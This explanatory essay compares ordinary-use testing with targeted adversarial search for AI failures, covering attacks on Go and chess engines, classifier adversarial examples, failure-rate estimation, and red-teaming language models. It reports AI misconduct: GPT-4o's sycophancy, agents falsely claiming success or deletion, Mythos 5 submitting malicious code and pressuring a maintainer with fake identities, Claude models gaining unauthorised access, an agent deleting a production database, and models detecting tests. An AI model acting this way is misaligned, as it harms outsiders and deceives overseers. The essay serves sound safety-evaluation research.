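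The researchers searched 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, had played against itself. In 13 of them, or 68%, they found an altered position in which KataGo with 50 visits made such a mistake. An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions, and they tried an average of about 90,000 per game, finding roughly one failure for every 130,000 positions tried. A tester who tried 1,000 random alterations would probably have concluded that KataGo was immune.

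Three amateurs checked 100 examples from across the experiments. In 90% of cases, they quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. They could always tell that the engine's new move was wrong when it had played without search, but only 70% of the time when it had used search, because its mistakes were subtler.

The results do not establish that KataGo has a blind spot at normal settings. Fifty visits is below both estimates of what KataGo needs to be superhuman. More search also made the attack less effective. With one added stone, it worked in 84% of games against the network alone and in 21% at 50 visits. Lan and colleagues report no success rates for the thousands of visits KataGo would use in a serious match.

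They also report that their method was usually more than 100 times faster than brute force. This speed-up is not comparable to the savings in the driving and humanoid tests, because it came from running the slow judge less often. They still had to test KataGo on tens of thousands of positions per game.

### Does a low failure rate make failures harder to reach?

Some researchers think the failures that search finds are closely linked to those that sampling finds. The best case for this comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered to make a classifier mislabel it, with changes too slight for a person to see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that such images exist because classifiers also make errors on images with random noise.

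Their argument starts with a linear classifier, for which a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the errors. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

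Each image in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers. Noise changes all of them at once, which moves a typical copy a distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the original. Almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary, so it doesn't bring the copy closer to an error. A search can move straight towards the boundary, so it finds an error more than 20 times closer to the original than the typical noisy copy is.

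Ford and colleagues found that several real classifiers came close to this prediction on most test images, even though they are not linear. They also cite a theorem that if any classifier, linear or not, gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within the distance *d* of an error. On this view, adversarial examples are to be expected, and the way to remove them is to reduce the error rate in noise to almost zero.

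The formula also implies that even a very low error rate offers little protection. If the classifier gets only one noisy copy in a million wrong, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.48. The failure is 10,000 times rarer than at an error rate of 1%, but a search has to go only about twice as far to reach it. So even where the link holds exactly, random sampling could easily miss a failure that an attacker would find nearby.

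Sampling can still reveal that a targeted search has missed errors. Several published defences against adversarial examples had seemed to work because they hid the signal that the usual search methods follow, but the errors remained. Ford and colleagues found that these defences did not improve accuracy in noise, so a test with random noise would have given their designers good reason to doubt them.

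The link is weaker for other kinds of error. Training on adversarial examples improved one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on noisy images but reduced its accuracy on the most severe contrast changes from 85% to 55%. The same kind of training made a handwritten-digit classifier more robust to small alterations without improving its accuracy on noisy images.

Go is even further from the theorem's conditions, because small changes to every point on the board can't turn an ordinary position into one with a large doomed loop. The evidence from engines is mixed, so playing strength is a poor guide to how easily a search will find an engine's worst mistakes. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four engines that Lan and colleagues tested, and its move choices were the hardest to corrupt. But its value network was easier to mislead than those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even though KataGo won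 more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero. After Tseng and colleagues gave KataGo nine rounds of defensive training, it was harder to attack but seemed slightly weaker at ordinary Go.

### What each method finds in chess

A tester can find an engine's errors by sampling positions, without waiting for it to lose. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for cases where a chess engine contradicted itself. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the positions before and after it must have the same value. If an engine evaluates them very differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which.

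The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that works much like KataGo, on 400,000 positions from master-level games. Using 400 visits, it evaluated positions on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In about 120 positions (0.03%), playing the engine's own recommended move changed its evaluation by more than 0.5. In one of them, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning but recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to zero.

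Sampling worked well here because a program could check every position automatically. Nobody had to wait for an opponent to punish a mistake.

Fluri and colleagues then compared sampling with a targeted search. They used artificial positions without pawns, where rotating the board should not change the evaluation. The search started with 1,000 random boards, kept those with the largest contradictions, swapped pieces between them and made small random changes. It repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting again. Sampling and each of three searches covered 50,000 boards, with Leela set to 1,600 visits.

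| Change in evaluation | Share of sampled boards | Share of searched boards, three runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The search found several times as many large contradictions as sampling did, but fewer small ones. The paper reports that it found up to nine times as many failures. The most extreme contradiction, a change of more than 1, appeared in only one of the three searches and never in the sample.

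The number of failures may overstate how much the search uncovered. The search created new boards from old ones, so many of its failures could be variations on the same position. Sampled failures are independent and probably more varied. Mazouni and colleagues saw signs of this in two of their seven tasks, where random testing found many types of failure while the guided programs concentrated on a few clusters.

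It is also unclear how many of these contradictions are blind spots. Giving Leela eight times as many visits reduced contradictory recommendations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. But a later paper, *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025), suggests from tests of Stockfish, another superhuman chess engine, that enough search removes most contradictions. The study repeated an experiment in which other researchers had found many contradictions while letting Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead. The original experiment tested more than 40,000 positions, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which reviews this work.

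Martin and colleagues got the same results at that depth. They then tested 21,000 positions from real games at a depth of 20, and contradictions were much rarer. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, every contradiction eventually disappeared as Stockfish searched deeper. The researchers traced most of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish searches moves, which changes when the board is flipped, and concluded that they were not a bug.

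A contradiction that disappears with a normal amount of search is not a blind spot. But consistent evaluations can still be wrong. An engine that fails to recognise a fortress may misjudge it in the same way however the board is turned.

Developers can also build a search into training. Normal self-play avoids some positions that the network badly misjudges, because the engine chooses other moves. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a form of chess self-play that steers games towards such positions so that the network can learn from them. The paper illustrates this with one game, which isn't enough to show how many errors the method would find that normal self-play misses.

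Random testing also makes it hard to choose between very reliable systems. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent. After 500,000 random runs, 36 had never failed, so the runs could not rank them. Guided testing soon made the weak ones fail and selected a version more than three times as reliable.

Replaying old failures is not an adequate substitute for a search. When the same researchers replayed the starts that had made the humanoid fall during training, they needed 10,000 runs to find a failure in the median agent, far fewer than with random testing. But one of the five agents had learned to survive all of those starts and still fell from others.

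### From a search result back to a natural rate

A tester who picks difficult cases will see more failures than users will. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose a small set of tasks for testing AI agents. They had a language model rate the difficulty of each task in a 500-task programming benchmark and ran only the 100 rated hardest. GPT-5.2 Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, failed 53.0% of these, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. Treating the first figure as a normal failure rate would therefore overstate that rate by about 26 percentage points.

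The gain was only about twofold because failures were already common. Even if every selected task had failed, the search would have found only 3.6 times as many failures as random choice. A good search can gain more when failures are rarer, but its raw results also become more misleading.

It is sometimes possible to correct for this by reweighting. If a shape arises in 0.1% of ordinary games and the engine fails in 80% of test games built around it, the shape accounts for failures in

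0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008

of ordinary games, or 0.08%. With 500 test games, the 80% figure would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. By contrast, 1,000 ordinary games would have a 45% chance of containing no such failure at all. But the answer is only as good as the estimate of how often the shape arises. If the true figure is 0.01%, the result is ten times too high.

Importance sampling applies the same correction case by case. The tester weights each failure by the probability of that case in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose half of 1,000 test games contain the shape. Each of those games has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the engine fails in 400 of them and in none of the others, the estimated rate is 400 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 0.08%.

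Uesato and colleagues also used this method to estimate how often their agents failed. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 guided runs instead of 11,000 random ones for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. Guidance reduced the number of runs roughly 14-fold and 34-fold, much less than it did for finding a single failure. The reduction was smaller because an estimate of the rate has to include every important kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure.

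If test games almost never include one kind of failure, the estimate can be far off. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this under-coverage. For example, another fatal shape might also arise in 0.1% of ordinary games but in only one test game in a million. In 1,000 test games, the tester will almost certainly never see it, so the estimate will leave it out. If it does appear, that game has a weight of 1,000 and adds 100 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

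One remedy is to include some ordinary games in the test. If they make up 10% of it, no game can have a weight above ten. The robot study mentioned earlier uses such a mixture. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests side by side and using the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

Results can't be reweighted when nobody knows how often the tested situations arise. Lan and colleagues found positions that mislead KataGo, but they could not steer an engine into them and did not measure how often players reach similar positions. Fluri and colleagues' search has the same problem, since its boards were artificial and it is hard to calculate how likely the search was to produce a particular board.

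A search may still reveal a pattern whose frequency testers can measure. Lan and colleagues noticed that the Go networks relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged KataGo's output with its output for a reordered list of moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on the network alone fell from 84% to 58%. A tester could search ordinary games for positions that follow a pointless move and check how often KataGo makes mistakes there.

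Cyclic groups are a harder case. Wu estimates that dangerous ones arise in fewer than one natural game in 1,000, and KataGo with 4,096 visits lost 97.3% of its games against the adversary. Multiplying these gives a loss rate of just under 0.1%. At the lower frequency of one game in 15,000, the loss rate would be about 0.0065%, and a tester would need around 46,000 ordinary games for a 95% chance of seeing one loss.

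Both figures are probably too high, because the 97.3% comes from games in which the adversary controlled how the group formed and when to attack it. In ordinary games, the opponent might leave the group alone, or the group might really be alive. A proper estimate would require KataGo to play out natural games with large loops against opponents who were just trying to win. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

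Even a good estimate would apply only to the games it came from. After Wang and colleagues published the cyclic attack, players began using it on public servers, so a rate based on earlier games would have been far too low for a bot those players could challenge.

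## Do AI systems outside games reveal their failures in ordinary use?

Language models get far more ordinary use than any Go engine. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million queries happens thousands of times daily, whereas someone who plays KataGo once a day could wait thousands of years for an error that rare. But a conversation doesn't end in a win or a loss, so users can easily overlook a failure, or even prefer it to a good answer.

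### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

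OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

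The update then generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It released the update, relying more on the test results than on the expert testers' impressions.

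More testing of the same kind would hardly have helped. If the model had flattered users in only one conversation in ten, 30 conversations would have had a 96% chance of including an example. The A/B test was also ordinary use, since real users asked their own questions. The model failed during the test, but the people judging the results didn't recognise the failure.

The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training, because OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings in the test and had just used similar ratings to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people will also do well in a test that measures approval. Similarly, when KataGo played itself, neither side noticed that a large group could die.

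It is less clear why the full release exposed what the A/B test had missed. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend, but doesn't say how many people complained or what they objected to. Perhaps the worst conversations were too rare to noticeably change the A/B test's averages, but a few striking ones were enough to cause alarm once everyone had the update. OpenAI later wrote that its testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". "Blind spot" fits the tests better than the model, because the model flattered users in many kinds of conversation.

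### Failures in ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results as they would an employee's work. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

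These failures were common enough to show up in a handful of tasks, so nobody had to search for them. Many of them are also probably not blind spots. A cluttered chart by Fable 5.1, for example, may just reflect a lack of design skill.

In one of the errors, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person with modest experience of such experiments would probably suspect the limit, but someone who read only the finished report could easily believe the finding. The graders caught the error because they were checking the work rather than just using it.

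Asking the model to check its own work may not be enough, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) to discover a new technique for training AI. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement from a method that human researchers had recently published. According to the article's subtitle, AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

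False reports of success also turned up when agents worked with real people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts and unrestricted command-line access, then let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Some agents reported that they had deleted confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible. Some researchers made harmless requests and others probed for weaknesses, so the study as a whole can't count as ordinary use. But such a false report would be just as hard to notice in an office, where people give an agent a job so they don't have to do it themselves.

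A grader can also see a failure where there is none. For example, if the official solution to a physics problem contains an error, a grader who relies on it will mark a model's correct answer wrong. AlphaGo's team made a similar mistake during game 5, when they thought the program was deluded about a position it was actually winning.

Such false alarms matter more as systems improve. Suppose that 4% of the answers in an answer key are wrong, and that a system's own mistakes never match them. If the system gets 40% of the problems wrong, about 6% of its apparent failures are errors in the key. If it gets only 2% wrong, the share rises to about 66%. A tester who counts a strong system's failures without rechecking each one may mostly be counting errors in the key.

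### An attack during a test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, noticed data leaving one of their test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in which an agent might have to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

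In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

The institute was measuring how well the models could hack. It was not trying to make them attack outsiders, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In that respect, the discovery resembles a failure in ordinary use. But the conditions were far from ordinary. Besides the open internet and the missing filters, faulty instructions in some runs made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with correct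 ones.

The test is therefore good evidence that the behaviour can arise without anyone seeking it, but a poor guide to how often it would arise elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. However, one agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and followed them, so the runs were not independent and the rate is less certain than the interval suggests, even for an identical test.

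A similar failure has occurred outside a test. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This failure surfaced readily because its target could read the attack and object. The institute's agents also ran into a suspicious maintainer, but its staff learned of their attack only from the Tor traffic, three days after the misconduct started, and nobody was monitoring the runs for it.

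### What the replays found

The investigation that followed was a targeted search. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They stopped just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that a model receives during a long task. The additions suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The researchers then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

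With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models.

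This looks more like a blind spot than most failures of language models do. Mythos 5 repeatedly misjudged one kind of situation that ordinary people judge correctly. More reasoning did not reliably correct the error, because the model often used its reasoning to explain why the target must be simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding tools that the maintainer was an AI, but a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file.

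The replays are even further from ordinary use than the original test, and models can sometimes tell that they are in a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Claude models, but it also mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing it, which the researchers think partly explains the improvement. A low failure rate in a staged test may therefore understate how often a model fails in ordinary use. A high rate may still be accurate even if the model says that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same while attacking real people.

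### Old failures in stored transcripts

Companies keep records of what their models do, so someone can find a failure long after it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all during cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

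Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI, and they contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

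That is reassuring, but the four cases are a weak test of the search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Using Claude to review Claude also carries some risk, because the reviewer may accept the same bad justifications as the agent. Anthropic reports that its models' biased reasoning has decreased over time and that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to it, so a different Claude model might well be a better reviewer.

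The transcripts came largely from tests and training, so they can't show how often users encounter such failures. Within privacy limits, a company could sample ordinary use by searching its users' conversations in the same way. But such a search finds only what its designers chose to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI was already collecting ratings and usage patterns from users, and these made the sycophantic model look like an improvement.

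### Forecasting rare behaviour before release

Developers want to know before release how often a model will misbehave. A test of 1,000 queries can easily find no failures even if the model will produce many once it handles millions. Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from tests that find no failures.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by running the query many times or, for a specific harmful answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each word. Two queries that both produced a safe answer may have very different chances of producing a harmful one.

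The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as the query becomes riskier. A result in the statistics of extreme values suggests that, among the riskiest queries, the scores should follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

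In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, from −6 to −4 in base 10, so the forecast continues in the same way:

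| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest query |
|---|---:|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

In this example, the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but the forecast would still warn the developer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries, they forecast the highest risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of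 the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The method also worked when no one was trying to misuse the model. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions on matters such as whether to seek power or avoid a shutdown, and used a model to generate 100,000 system prompts for jobs such as sales or medical assistance. They forecast the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose the bad option under the worst system prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, and 14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice.

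All the queries were artificial, and the simulated releases were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. The forecasts also depend on users asking the same kinds of question as the testers did. Ten queries provide little information about a failure with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of not including it. The ten riskiest queries will then reflect other problems, and extrapolating from them will give the wrong forecast. A cyclic group is a rare trigger, so this method would probably have missed KataGo's weakness.

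### Searching with natural prompts

A targeted search for inputs that trigger a failure may find ones that no user would ever type. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) notes that popular search methods often produce gibberish. The paper instead trains a second language model, the investigator, to write prompts that draw out a chosen behaviour. Because the investigator starts as an ordinary language model, its prompts tend to stay readable.

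Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used the same approach in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, its 2025 study of rare and harmful responses. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it trained agents to write realistic prompts for openly available models such as Llama and Qwen. It also introduced a propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a plain-language description. This lets a tester state a minimum rate for a behaviour in response to a prompt, even if the behaviour is too rare to appear in a small sample.

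By July 2026, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues had collected more than 1,300 patterns of strange or harmful behaviour in six openly available models (*WeirdChat*, 2026). They looked only for behaviour that a single message could trigger. Some of the triggers were quite innocent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about ethics, and Nemotron 3 Ultra responded to a request for a friendship ritual by encouraging self-injury. When the researchers ran each kind of prompt many times, some behaviours appeared in about 1% of responses and others in almost all of them.

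Those percentages leave out how often people send such prompts, so they are not failure rates in ordinary use. If one query in a million resembled the prompt and the model misbehaved in 1% of its responses to those queries, the behaviour would appear about once in 100 million queries. A developer sampling queries would almost certainly miss it. But a service with a billion queries a day would produce about ten cases daily, any of which could harm somebody.

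The search also needs a reliable judge. Chowdhury and colleagues had a language model score the responses, and an early version counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. An automated search tends to exploit such errors, because a prompt that fools the judge counts as a success. People therefore reviewed the results and corrected the scoring rules over several rounds.

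Anthropic has tried to stay closer to real use by searching for categories of query instead of individual prompts, whose exact wording may never recur. A category that covers many users' questions is likely to matter in practice. A developer who can also measure how common the category is in real conversations can reweight the search result into an estimate for ordinary use.

### Where the comparison with engines breaks down

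In language models, as in Go engines, common failures surface without a search, while rare ones often need one. Self-play penalises a Go engine for any error that loses games, so the errors that remain are mostly rare or hard to exploit. Training a chatbot on users' ratings, by contrast, penalises only what users dislike. It can leave a common failure in place if users don't notice it, and it apparently made GPT-4o's flattery worse because users liked it. A mature chatbot may therefore still fail often in ways that users like or don't notice.

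Ordinary use also changes more for a chatbot than for a Go engine. People still play Go on the same board under much the same rules, and a released KataGo network does not change. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. After the sycophancy episode, it also realised that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A failure rate measured before such changes may be badly out of date, even if the test was large and used real users' queries.

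Finally, researchers can ask a language model about its own mistake. KataGo's estimate stays wrong until the cyclic group is almost captured, and KataGo gives no second answer to compare it with. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when the researchers questioned it separately, so they could detect a problem by comparing its answers with its actions. Testing a model only by asking it questions can miss the problem, because the model may answer correctly and still attack.

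## Which failures matter most for deployment?

A developer with limited time may have to choose whether to first fix a system's frequent small mistakes or a rare flaw that an attacker could exploit. Some researchers prioritize ordinary failures, which happen without anyone trying to cause them, while others prioritize searched failures, which someone causes on purpose after finding a flaw. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), AI safety research has leaned towards accidents and developed somewhat separately from AI security research.

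### The case for ordinary failures

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that real attackers would use the attacks most researchers were defending against. The usual example was a stop sign altered slightly to make a self-driving car misread it. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs over, some junctions are missing signs, and people wear T-shirts printed with road signs. Self-driving cars have to handle all of these situations anyway, and a car that can will also handle most vandalism.

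An attacker may be able to cause errors with unaltered inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits normal inputs and hopes the system gets one wrong. If a classifier misjudges 2% of normal images, an attacker who submits 100 has an 87% chance of causing at least one error. Many published defences against small alterations made classifiers worse on normal images, which made this attack easier. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it with objects such as a granola bar.

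Spammers and malware authors attack classifiers all the time, and Gilmer and colleagues wanted defences to start from what these attackers actually do. In their paper, they praise an earlier spam filter because it was built to handle deliberate misspellings that spammers were using.

More recent evidence for putting ordinary failures first comes from AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, with no attackers involved. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

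One of their measures shows why accuracy is not enough. If *p* is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. One always completes the same 60 out of 100, so its chance of success *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and its average consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of completing each task, so its consistency is only 0.04. A company can give the first agent only the tasks it completes, but has to check everything the second one does.

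Failures like these have already harmed users. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The tests covered only two benchmarks, one with just 26 usable tasks, and developers have released stronger models since.

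### The case for searched failures

FAR AI, the research group behind much of the work on attacking KataGo, emphasises that once someone finds a flaw, people can use it repeatedly. In 2023, Gleave and colleagues concluded from the Go results that deploying AI in any security-critical setting was unwise. People who could profit from disrupting infrastructure or automated trading have a reason to look for flaws.

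In its 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any machine learning system then in existence that does a non-trivial task. The group knew of no such system that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Ordinary software has flaws too, but the group notes that serious ones in major operating systems have become hard to find, whereas machine learning systems are often easy to exploit.

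The argument about easier routes looks weaker once someone has done the search. Few people would use six years of processor time to win a game of Go, but the cyclic attack became the easy route once club players could copy it.

In a section of a paper he wrote with Gilmer and others, Ian Goodfellow argued that the number of possible errors usually matters little for security. He thought it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it against other systems. His co-authors disagreed and thought that a classifier that makes more mistakes should generally be easier to attack. KataGo's results support his view. The program almost never loses an ordinary game to a cyclic group, but it lost nearly every game to an opponent who knew how to create one.

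Gleave and colleagues at FAR AI accept that cyclic positions are rare in human games. In its essay, FAR AI also accepts that a system with good aims is not necessarily dangerous just because someone can exploit it, and is more concerned about AI systems that train or check other AI systems.

Gleave and colleagues also see failures found by adversarial search as a warning for systems that face no attacker. Conditions in use always differ somewhat from those in training, so the same weakness could cause trouble by accident. The evidence from Go gives this limited support, because KataGo so rarely loses an ordinary game because of cyclic groups.

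Both sides recognise that defending a system against attacks can make it worse at its normal work. FAR AI's essay gives the example of DensePure, an image classifier guaranteed to resist very small alterations. In 2022 it classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, a rate that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier.

Whether such a defence is worth having depends on how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share *a* of the inputs, the overall error rate is

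(1 − a) × normal error rate + a × error rate under attack

In a comparison by Gilmer and colleagues, a defended classifier does better than an undefended one if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. This threshold implies that the defence lowers the error rate under attack by about 13 percentage points for each point it adds to the normal error rate. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error under attack did 100 times as much harm as a normal one, the defence would be worthwhile even if attackers supplied only one input in 1,300.

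### Counting expected failures

The two kinds of failure depend on different quantities:

Expected ordinary failures = uses × failure rate

Expected searched failures = attempts × success rate of a known trick

If a system fails in one of every million ordinary uses, a million uses will produce one failure on average. A thousand attempts with a trick that makes it fail 90% of the time will produce 900. So an extremely low failure rate in ordinary use is little help in predicting how many failures there will be once someone knows a trick.

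But ordinary failures outnumber those 900 if more than about one in 1,100 of the million uses fails. An agent that fails at 10% of its tasks would produce 100,000 ordinary failures, more than 100 times as many. For systems that still fail this often, the first position is usually right about which kind of failure is more common. The second position becomes stronger as ordinary use gets more reliable, unless the trick's success rate falls too.

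An adversary who finds a flaw can keep causing failures until the developer fixes it. At 100 attempts a day and a 90% success rate, the adversary causes 900 failures if the fix takes ten days and 9,000 if it takes 100 days.

A fix may also stop only one version of the trick, as *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* showed with retrained cyclic adversaries. If attackers need 30 days after each fix to find a new variant, and the developer needs ten days to fix it, the system is open to attack a quarter of the time.

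### OpenAI Five against the public

These formulas treat ordinary users and attackers as separate groups. In practice, many users can together find a trick, even if each tries the system only a few times. The public games of OpenAI Five in 2019 are an example.

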